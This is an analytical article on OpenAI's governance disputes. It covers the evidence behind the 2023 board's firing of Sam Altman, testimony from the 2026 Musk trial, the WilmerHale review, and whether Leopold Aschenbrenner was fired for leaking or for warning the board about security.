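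*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, citing the *New Yorker*, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. It also explains that Murati reached that view by comparing Altman's statement with what Kwon was saying and finding that they "were not the same thing". She called the difference a "misalignment", a milder word than "lie" that leaves room for a misunderstanding. Kwon is best placed to confirm what he told each of them.

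Sutskever had included this episode in his memo, but in his deposition he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He also realised that he had known only second-hand whether Altman wanted it to. These gaps matter more for judging the safety of OpenAI's releases than for judging Altman's honesty. If Kwon had given no such opinion, Altman's statement was false even if the model later went through a full review.

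Altman made the statement to an executive rather than to the directors, so it is only indirect evidence about his candour with the board. It closely resembles Toner's complaint about the GPT-4 features, since in both cases Altman allegedly claimed a clearance that nobody had given. The two accounts come from different people, so each makes the other somewhat easier to believe.

Murati's other answers were less specific. When asked if she had found Altman candid with her by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always", according to a reporter's post that Harrison Dupré reproduced. She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other. She said her main worry was that he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

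Yet Murati had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart. She was the first to sign the staff letter calling for his return. Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and had seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize how much her own position would influence the outcome.

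Murati probably believed her complaints about Altman, even though she later changed sides. Field describes a document from 30 September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, in which she told Altman that his constant changes of priority were causing chaos. She also asked him to bring concerns about her work to her directly instead of letting her hear them from others. In her deposition she stood by those criticisms and called them "completely management related". The simplest reading is that she found Altman unreliable, said so to the directors, and still thought that removing him would do more harm than keeping him. Her evidence supports the claim that he was not always candid, but she now runs her own AI company, so she is not a disinterested witness.

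### The trial

Toner told the jury by video that there had been "no one single cause" for the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the directors had talked of a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence that the information they received was good enough to make informed decisions.

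Altman could explain away any one incident, as Toner said he did, so it is fair to look at the incidents together. But people who already distrust someone tend to read ambiguous incidents in the worst way and then count each one as further proof. The argument from a pattern is therefore only as strong as the incidents that are convincing on their own. The ChatGPT launch is convincing, and the false report of McCauley's views probably is too.

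Altman testified on 12 May 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026), Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking Altman if he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. He conceded that he had told the occasional lie and had heard people call him deceptive. Asked about the board's stated reason for dismissing him, he said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. SiliconANGLE reported that he said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board".

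At least in the press accounts, this was more a denial of the general charge than an answer to each accusation. Molo's questions did not prove much either. Almost any honest witness would have to admit to an occasional lie, and when Molo mentioned a few more people and government bodies that he believed Altman had lied to, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence".

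On 18 May, after a trial with more than 20 witnesses and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow its finding, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

So the jury never decided if the accusations against OpenAI's leaders were true. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* quotes James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, as saying that "the whole thing ended on a calendar". Even a victory for Musk would not have settled the question of candour. He had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he funded into a business for private gain. A jury could have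 accepted or rejected that argument regardless of whether it thought Altman had been honest with his directors in 2023. The trial remains useful on this question because people who had spoken to reporters, or had said nothing publicly, had to answer hostile lawyers under oath.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI had already commissioned an investigation of its own. According to the reporter Ronan Farrow, the departing directors demanded one as a condition of leaving. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a committee to oversee it and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it (OpenAI, 2023). The firm began work on 8 December 2023. It read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, its advisers and OpenAI executives.

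OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement "accurately recounted" their decision and their reasons for it. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared full confidence in him.

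WilmerHale's finding about the statement means that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he was not candid, but it does not mean that they were right about him. Conduct can also be dishonest without requiring dismissal. The published summary contains no finding on ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or any of the other accusations, so it does not establish whether they were true. It does count against what Altman said at the trial, where he doubted that candour was the directors' full reason. WilmerHale, which OpenAI's own board had hired, concluded that the directors had described their reasons accurately.

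The finding about safety is consistent with the several accusations that concern safety reviews, because the directors could object to inaccurate information about a review without thinking that the product was dangerous. Campbell said the model in India posed no huge risk, and Murati called her concerns managerial. Mowshowitz, who is critical of Altman, likewise concluded from Sutskever's deposition that the dispute had mostly been about lying and management rather than AI safety. No evidence supports the popular story that the directors had seen a frightening technical breakthrough, and Toner denied it in 2024.

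Outsiders cannot check the review, which is its main weakness. Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings and wrote no report. The public received only OpenAI's announcement of about 800 words. Farrow contrasted this with the firm's published investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of pages. Many of the legal experts he spoke to found the lack of a written report extraordinary.

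Accounts differ even on who received the briefings. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received one. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow this was a lie, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. A company that wanted to show that its chief executive had been honest would have had good reason to publish a written report, although there are also innocent reasons to avoid writing one, such as the risk that opponents in a lawsuit will obtain it.

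The committee was also in an awkward position, because a finding of serious dishonesty would have reopened the crisis. Altman was already back in his job, and most of the staff had threatened to leave without him. Farrow described Taylor and Summers as directors Altman had helped install. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but had been too far from the process to judge the investigation. The conclusions therefore deserve less weight than the volume of documents and interviews would suggest, though none of this shows that WilmerHale got anything wrong.

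### The *New Yorker* investigation

Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker* in April 2026, shortly before the trial. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that they had obtained memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors had seen the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted.

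Amodei's notes matter because he left OpenAI before ChatGPT existed, so his complaints are probably independent of what Murati told Sutskever three years later. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that Altman once called in Amodei and his sister and accused them of working against him, naming another executive as his source. When that executive came into the room and denied having said it, Altman denied having made the accusation. The story fits the other accusations very well, but Amodei is hardly a neutral source, since he has an old quarrel with Altman and now runs OpenAI's closest rival.

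Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people, and to Altman more than a dozen times. They found no single decisive piece of evidence, and Marantz described a small accumulation of detailed patterns. A majority of their sources said they could not rely on what Altman told them. That share is striking, but people in the same industry have often heard the same stories, and people with a grievance are more willing to talk to reporters.

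The reporters spent months looking into damaging rumours about Altman's personal life, which his rivals had been circulating, and found nothing to support them. Their rejection of these rumours makes the investigation more credible. The investigation also covered much more than Altman's dealings with the board. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), an interview with the reporters by the law professor Kate Klonick for the website Lawfare, included possible fraud and national security among its topics. Much of what the reporters found concerns Altman's character in general, and only part of it concerns what he told OpenAI's directors in 2022 and 2023.

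### Did he mean to deceive them?

Altman told Farrow that the complaints came from a tendency to please people and avoid conflict. He said this tendency had caused him problems earlier in his career and that he had at least partly overcome it. Farrow had heard much harsher descriptions but was inclined towards a less Machiavellian reading.

A wish to please explains some of the accusations better than others. A man who hates disappointing people might well tell Sutskever and Pachocki different things about who would be in charge. He might also tell a director that a colleague agreed with her, or take a lawyer's hesitant remark as permission. It is harder to see why he would not mention the Startup Fund, unless he expected the news to cause an argument. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has defended Altman more broadly as "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most".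 Achiam works for Altman, but he had also recently criticised some of the company's legal tactics in public.

The directors said that Altman was not consistently candid and that this stopped them from doing their job. Both could be true even if he meant well and was telling people what they wanted to hear, so the directors did not need to settle his motives to make the claim. His motives mattered more to the choice of remedy. If he mainly avoided awkward conversations, the board might have managed with written reports, a register of his interests and direct access to the safety committee's decisions. If he was deceiving the directors on purpose, he could have worked around all of these. The directors concluded that they could no longer believe what he told them, but they acted without first putting the accusations to him and hearing his answers.

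## What did the firing of Altman change?

Altman was running OpenAI again within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Their replacements have the same legal power to remove him, but they know that using it could lead most of the staff to leave. Altman returned partly because the old directors never properly explained the firing, but staff and investors also had reasons to want him back that no explanation would have removed.

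### From the dismissal to the return

The four directors signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday 16 November 2023, according to trial exhibits that Field describes. Sutskever told Altman the news on a video call at noon on Friday. Brockman, whom the directors had left out, learned in a separate call that he would lose his board seat but could stay on as president. He resigned the same day, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (2023). Pachocki and two others also left that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

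The directors gave their reasons in one short paragraph of OpenAI's announcement. They wrote that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman not consistently candid with them and that they no longer had confidence in him. The company declined to tell reporters what he had not been candid about. The directors wrote more about Murati, the new interim chief executive, in whom they had "the utmost confidence". Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, did not publicly oppose the decision at first, saying that it remained committed to Murati and her team.

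Over the weekend the directors negotiated with Altman about his return while also looking for a replacement. D'Angelo tried to find a new board that everyone could accept, but Altman told Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected the proposal and were preparing a "plan b". The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that the trial confirmed that the two companies met. In Sutskever's account, which Toner disputes, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and the other directors liked the idea much more than he did. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

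On Sunday 19 November the directors issued a second statement standing by their decision. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on it. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who held the post until 21 November, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman asked Murati how things were going, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." Altman offered to walk away if that would help.

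Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and every OpenAI employee. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, describes texts in which Lightcap estimated that paying the employees for their OpenAI equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units. The lower figure was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. It averages roughly $30 million per employee, although founders and early staff must have held far more than most.

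More than 750 employees, about 95% of the staff, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman and Brockman returned. Murati, whose name came first on the letter, told Microsoft's chief technology officer on Monday morning that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed too. Sutskever later testified that he changed sides because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". He said he had not been concerned about losing his vested equity, which was worth about $4 billion.

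The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman also accepted the outside investigation that WilmerHale later conducted. Toner later complained that employees had heard of only two possible outcomes, the end of the company or Altman's immediate return with a board of his own choosing, but the deal was neither.

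### Why the directors said so little

Toner said on the 2024 podcast that the directors had told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to "pull out all the stops" to undermine them if he suspected anything. That was a good reason for secrecy before noon on Friday, but it does not explain why they kept quiet once he knew.

The directors were also protecting Murati, according to Hagey's account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #12* (2025). They felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence came from her, because they were counting on her support and exposing her as a source would have made her position as interim chief executive very awkward. Mowshowitz objects that this cannot explain why they failed to give Murati their reasons. But by early Monday she was texting Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", although by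 then they were about to replace her or had already done so.

The role of legal advice is harder to establish. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, which relays reporting by The Verge, suggests that the directors had poor legal guidance but adds that the evidence had not shown whether they sought any. Toner's reference to a legal team implies that they did, but nobody has published what the lawyers told them. Lawyers commonly advise clients to say little about a dismissal, because detailed accusations can lead to a defamation suit. Toner also said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, as Robison reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023). The directors' caution was understandable on Friday, but a lawsuit was surely the smaller risk by Monday, when nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave.

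Altman's allies described the firing as a coup by people who feared AI. On 22 November, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the directors about a discovery that the researchers thought could threaten humanity, and that the letter was one of several factors in the firing. The story spread quickly, perhaps because OpenAI's founders had warned about dangerous AI and the directors had given no more specific explanation. Toner later denied that a breakthrough had caused the firing.

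One text message suggests that the directors were thinking about advanced AI. In the middle of the crisis, Murati texted Altman that they did not want his "hand on agi". This was her summary of their view, and it is consistent with the directors' own explanation. People who think a chief executive misleads them have an obvious reason not to want him in charge of a powerful technology, even if nobody has discovered anything alarming.

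The silence also made Altman look better. Meyer (2024) recalls in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud* that Altman had seemed to be the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs". That impression weakened only when Toner gave examples on the podcast, six months after Altman won his job back.

### Would a fuller statement have worked?

According to Heath, McCauley agreed in her deposition that six matters had contributed to the decision to fire Altman. Five were accusations that he had withheld or misstated facts, and the sixth was his delay over adding an AI safety expert to the board. Only one, about the legal opinion on GPT-4 Turbo, clearly depended on Murati's screenshots, so the directors could have published most of the list without exposing Murati.

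In a public explanation of the firing, the directors would have had to leave out much of Sutskever's memo, because he had not checked its claims. Toner later repeated on a podcast the claim that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, who co-founded the incubator, promptly contradicted her, saying that its leaders had asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. A mistake like that in November 2023 would have given Altman's supporters an easy way to discredit the rest of the directors' explanation.

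A short, accurate list would probably have helped. The employees who signed the letter complained about the "process" by which the directors had removed Altman and Brockman. Most of them had never seen the screenshots and complaints that Murati and Sutskever had given the board. Microsoft had not yet taken Altman's side in public. Toner testified that Murati had told the directors she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would do that, so each side was waiting for the other.

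Murati and Sutskever knew more about the complaints against Altman than anyone else on the staff, yet both signed the letter calling for his return. The same evidence was unlikely to dissuade hundreds of engineers with a lucrative share sale pending. Toner named the sale as one reason staff backed Altman, along with loyalty to their teams and fear that he would retaliate against critics. Investors did not need to be persuaded either, since Microsoft could hire the staff and rebuild much of the company itself.

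The number of signatures is a poor measure of how far staff trusted Altman. Campbell testified that she signed because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise disintegrate and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Employees also had a financial reason to do what they expected most of their colleagues to do, because their equity would be valuable if most people stayed but worth little if most left. Once several hundred people had signed, even an employee who agreed with the directors had good reason to sign.

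This made timing very important. A specific statement on Friday, publicly endorsed by Murati, might have persuaded enough people that the company would survive without Altman, in which case it probably would have. The same statement on Monday would have come too late, and without Murati it would probably have failed even on Friday. So the directors' biggest mistake may have been acting before they had her firm commitment, rather than publishing too little.

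### The decision, the silence and the preparation

The decision to act was reasonable. The directors believed they could not trust what Altman told them, and Toner said they had already tried to fix this with better procedures. They had also discussed adding an AI safety researcher to the board. The candidates included Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, but the directors could not agree. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to the deadlock by proposing people with commercial backgrounds instead.

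The directors also had some reason to hurry. In April 2023 Altman had proposed that D'Angelo leave the board, citing a conflict of interest that Toner thought fell well short of the standard the directors had agreed on. In October he sought Toner's removal. If he had replaced either of them with an ally, the board would have split three to three and could no longer have removed him.

Mowshowitz goes further and argues that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what happened. They could also have been honest but mistaken about some incidents. Even if they were right about all of them, it might have been wise to try a lesser remedy first.

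Withholding the reasons is much harder to defend. Secrecy before the vote served a clear purpose, and so did protecting a source. But the directors were asking hundreds of people to risk their jobs and savings for a decision the board would not explain, even as its support collapsed. They could at least have asked Murati on Friday what she would let them publish.

The board's preparation was even worse. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, although Toner said the directors had talked intensively for several weeks. They told Murati only the evening before and had no permanent successor ready. They also removed Brockman from the board while apparently expecting him to keep working for them. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". That was a serious misjudgement, because the employees would soon be able to sell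 their equity.

At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner answering that it would be consistent. She had a point in principle, since the directors owed their duty to the charity's purposes rather than to the survival of the business. But it was a bad argument to make to executives whose help she needed, and Sutskever himself thought that in this case destroying OpenAI was "definitely" not consistent with the mission.

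### The new board and its powers

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when three new directors also joined. Platformer described the new board as more business-minded and noted that it had stood by Altman as questions grew about his outside interests. McCauley had doubted from the start that Taylor could be impartial. She testified that Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before the firing, and that Taylor may have mentioned his many connections to Altman as a concern. Taylor told the jury in 2026 that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent the board a note listing them. If so, the new directors knew more about those conflicts than the old ones did.

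Altman's management seems to have changed less. Murati, who stayed at the company after his return, testified that he still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

Before the firing, Altman liked to say that the board could fire him and that this was important. Mowshowitz thinks this assurance now means very little in practice. The board kept the legal power, but any director who wants to use it needs a successor the staff will accept and has to expect Microsoft or another rich company to offer everyone jobs. Any board would find it hard to remove a chief executive whom employees and investors want to keep, but the directors of OpenAI's charity were supposed to be able to overrule people with money at stake.

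After the restructuring in October 2025, the charity can still in principle replace the directors of the business and, through them, the chief executive. But its incentives have changed because it now holds ordinary shares, and a crisis that drove away the staff would destroy much of the money it has for charitable work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Musk asked the court to unwind the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman, but lost.

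The firing does not explain all of this. OpenAI needed enormous sums for computing power and would probably have tried to loosen the profit caps anyway. The events of November 2023 may have made investors more eager for a conventional structure, and they led to the departure of three directors who might have resisted one, but no public document shows how much either factor mattered.

### Altman's reputation after the trial

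The firing also produced much of the evidence Musk's lawyers used against Altman. In cross-examination they cited eight people, including Musk, who had said Altman misled or lied to others, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Investors appear to have cared more about the verdict. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called it a "huge win" for Altman and OpenAI despite the "scrapes and bruises", and the company continued to plan a share offering that could value it at $1 trillion. Rubinowitz, the trial lawyer, thought large investors would read the transcript and judge Altman's credibility for themselves before buying. Ives and Rubinowitz are both outsiders, and their opinions don't show what investors privately think of Altman.

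The public's view is even less clear. Axios reported in May 2026 that approval of AI in general had fallen below approval of the war in Iran, but that figure reflects much more than one trial. Axios also judged that the case had left Altman in a stronger position, because a victory for Musk could have forced Altman out a second time.

### Did the firing weaken the oversight it was meant to defend?

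There is a strong case that the firing weakened the board's power over Altman. Before November 2023, he had some reason to keep the directors satisfied, because nobody knew what would happen if they dismissed him. The firing showed that he could return within a week. The directors most willing to challenge him had gone, and their successors had seen the consequences of challenging him. Zilis, who had left the board before the firing, testified that the aftermath also changed her view of Microsoft. She recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. A more patient board might have kept its majority, collected better evidence and acted later with Murati's open support.

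The directors' defenders can reply that the firing exposed a weakness that was already there, since the staff could always have left for Microsoft. Waiting might not have preserved the board's majority either, because Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo and Toner. On this view, the directors used a power they were about to lose, and the public learned that the charity's control was much weaker than Altman had told the Senate. Toner and McCauley drew that lesson in 2024, when they argued in *The Economist* that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

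The reply is right about the underlying weakness but understates the damage. An untested power can still restrain someone who is unsure whether it would work, and the failed attempt removed most of that doubt. The directors probably left OpenAI's board weaker than they found it, mainly because of how they carried out the firing. Outsiders gained information, but most of it came much later, from a podcast, a reporter's book and a lawsuit that the directors had not planned.

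## Was Leopold Aschenbrenner fired for leaking or for warning the board?

OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking, but his earlier warning to the board probably contributed to the decision. He says the company told him so at the time. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to the dismissal, and outsiders have seen no document that would settle the matter. Later evidence supports a good part of his warning.

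### Two documents

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote two documents that people often confuse. The first was a memo about weaknesses in OpenAI's security, which he gave to colleagues and managers and later to some directors. The second was a collection of ideas about preparing for AGI, which he sent to three researchers outside the company. The alleged leak was the second document. OpenAI has not publicly accused him of sending the security memo to any outsider.

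Press summaries tend to merge the alleged leak with the warning to the board. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) says that OpenAI accused him of improperly sharing confidential information and that he replied he had been raising security concerns. A reader would naturally assume that the accusation and the reply were about the same document.

### Aschenbrenner's account

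Most of the details come from an interview that Aschenbrenner gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. He said he thought OpenAI's protections were "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or its most important research methods. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.) He put this in a memo and showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later the company had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of directors. He said the board had apparently "hassled leadership about security", and within days he learned that senior managers were very unhappy that he had sent the directors the memo.

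Human resources then gave him an official warning for going to the board. He says someone in the department told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He admits he was probably not very diplomatic.

Aschenbrenner wrote the preparedness document in about September 2023, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team. He spent a day on it and used his work account to share it with the three researchers, which he cites as a sign that he was hiding nothing. He says he removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing it, and that the researchers could not open its link to some internal slides. He also says OpenAI staff asked outsiders for comments in this way all the time.

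In spring 2024 a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner, and the conversation soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AGI, how much security it needed and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He thought the directors should probably resign, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them.

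OpenAI also spoke to a couple of his colleagues and went through his digital records, where it found the preparedness document. He recalls four reasons for the dismissal:

- He had leaked the preparedness document. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company cited one line, which gave 2027–2028 as the planning date for AGI and mentioned not setting timelines for preparedness.
- He had not been forthcoming with the investigators. He says he had simply forgotten who received a document that was more than six months old.
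- He had talked about policy with outsiders in ways the company disliked. For example, he had told someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project.
- He already had a warning on his record. He says the company told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* accurately summarises Aschenbrenner's grievance, but he made a narrower claim when Patel pressed him. He said the alleged leak was the offence and the earlier warning was the reason for the heavier penalty.

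### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has never published its own detailed account of why it fired Aschenbrenner. The Information, which first reported the dismissal, attributed the allegation of leaking to one unnamed person and could not establish what had leaked. In July 2024 a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the *New York Times* that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation". *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the article, also quotes her as saying that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

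Bourgeois' denial conflicts with the natural reading of Aschenbrenner's account, but both could be literally true. A company that disciplines an employee for how he raised a concern can say that the concern itself was not the problem. In the quoted statement, she did not address whether HR had warned him or whether the warning had made his punishment worse. OpenAI did not answer Transformer's questions in June 2024, and in July 2026 a spokesman referred CNBC to the company's earlier statements. Employers often refuse to discuss why they dismissed someone, so OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that Aschenbrenner is right.

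| Aschenbrenner's claim | Support from anyone else |
|---|---|
| He sent directors a memo about security | The *New York Times* reported it, and OpenAI acknowledges that he raised concerns |
| HR warned him for doing so and called his worry about China racist | None |
| A lawyer asked about his loyalty | None |
| OpenAI's formal reason was leaking | The Information's source |
| The leak was the preparedness document | No public confirmation from OpenAI |
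| The memo turned a warning into a dismissal | None, and OpenAI denies that his concerns caused the dismissal |

There are some reasons to believe Aschenbrenner on the unsupported points. He described particular conversations that OpenAI could have contradicted, and he volunteered facts that did not help him, such as his lack of tact, which people who worked with him confirm. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into...* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a current OpenAI researcher who found his readiness to annoy senior people alarming. But he has an obvious interest in how his dismissal sounds, and he may have left out facts that would make the company's decision look more reasonable.

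Aschenbrenner says a few dozen former colleagues thought the reasons for his firing were "insane". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI while Aschenbrenner was there, told CNBC that leadership seemed to have "overreacted" to Aschenbrenner's sharing of information. Aaronson liked him, and he and the other colleagues may not have known what the investigators had found.

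Goldman also reports that several researchers described a holiday party at which Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two of Goldman's sources said they had overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny, through spokespeople, that the exchange happened. OpenAI's reasons for dismissing Aschenbrenner had nothing to do with it, so the story, if true, would count against his general discretion more than it would explain why he lost his job.

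### How serious was the alleged leak?

Aschenbrenner argues that the line about 2027–2028 could not have been confidential, because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team four years to solve its problem. Four years from July 2023 is July 2027, so the dates roughly match, and Transformer accepted the point. But by his own description, the line also mentioned not setting timelines for preparedness. If this described OpenAI's planning, an outsider could not have learned it from the four-year goal. Disclosing it might have embarrassed the company but would hardly have helped a competitor build a model.

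The more important unknown is what prompted the investigation. If OpenAI found the preparedness document only by going through his records, it must have started looking for some other reason. It may have been trying to trace a different leak, or a manager may have wanted grounds to dismiss him. The questions about loyalty make the second explanation more plausible, but only Aschenbrenner has described them.

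OpenAI fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, also for alleged leaking. According to The Information, he worked on reasoning and had spent some time on the safety team. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. None of these reports explained what Izmailov had allegedly leaked or whether his case was connected to Aschenbrenner's. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* speculated that the leaks might have concerned Q*, a reasoning project that had become public the previous autumn, mainly because it seemed to fit the two men's work. Aschenbrenner says his alleged leak concerned something else.

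Nobody has connected Izmailov with the security memo, so his dismissal suggests that OpenAI was willing to fire a researcher for leaking alone. This makes it somewhat more likely that Aschenbrenner would have been fired even without the memo, though Izmailov's alleged leak may have been much more serious.

Management may also have stopped trusting Aschenbrenner for broader reasons. He had pressed executives to keep the company's public commitments and had questioned whether it should build AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments. He told Patel that it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to say that he and the company no longer agreed and should part ways. But OpenAI had promoted him only a few months before it fired him, with strong support from Sutskever, so the security memo did not immediately end his prospects there. By April 2024 Sutskever had lost his board seat and much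 of his influence. Most likely, the memo was one of several things that led management to distrust Aschenbrenner, and the preparedness document gave the company a formal reason to fire him.

### The 2023 intrusion

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The *New York Times* made the details of the incident public more than a year later, citing two people familiar with it.

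OpenAI executives told employees about the hack at a meeting in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

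The Star's reprint places Aschenbrenner's memo to the board after this intrusion and treats the intrusion as the incident he mentioned to Patel. But he remembers writing the memo a few weeks before the incident, and he may not have joined OpenAI early enough for that. He said OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first equity vests. Companies usually set this at one year, so he would have joined in about April 2023. By then executives were already telling staff about the intrusion. He may have started earlier, or he may have meant a later incident that is still secret. Patel's website once linked his remark to a particular news item, then added a note that this was not the incident he had meant.

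The intrusion supports part of the memo. Aschenbrenner had worried about the theft of research secrets, and a hacker stole some, although outsiders cannot tell how valuable they were. If one person could do this alone, a foreign intelligence service could presumably have done at least as much. But a discussion forum that hundreds of employees use is much easier to enter than a well-guarded store of model weights, which the hacker did not reach.

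Whether the protections were "egregiously insufficient" also depends on the attacker, since OpenAI could have had good security for a young software company and still been unable to keep out a determined government. Matt Knight, its head of security, said the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner says managers always called security their top priority, but chose something else when security required serious money or inconvenience. An outside audit from 2023 could show who was right, but OpenAI has not published one.

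As Aschenbrenner reports it, HR's remark about racism is hard to defend. Spying by China was an ordinary concern for an American technology company, and Microsoft's president testified to Congress in June 2024 about Chinese hackers who had used the company's systems to attack federal networks. But HR may have worried that the memo cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues. American law forbids OpenAI to refuse to hire people because of their nationality, and such a memo would have been a real problem. Outsiders can't tell whether the memo did this without seeing the text.

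A theft in 2023 would probably have done modest harm. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the *Times* in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest model would probably not do great harm to society. The memo makes more sense as a warning about later models, since a company needs time to build strong security.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI later worried much more openly about Chinese spying. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had overhauled its security. The Decoder's summary of the report describes "information tenting", which limits staff to projects they are cleared for. During development of the o1 model, for example, employees on the project could discuss it only with others who had access. The company also kept internal systems off the internet unless someone had approved a connection. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, adds that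 OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners and believed Chinese rivals were systematically stealing its advances.

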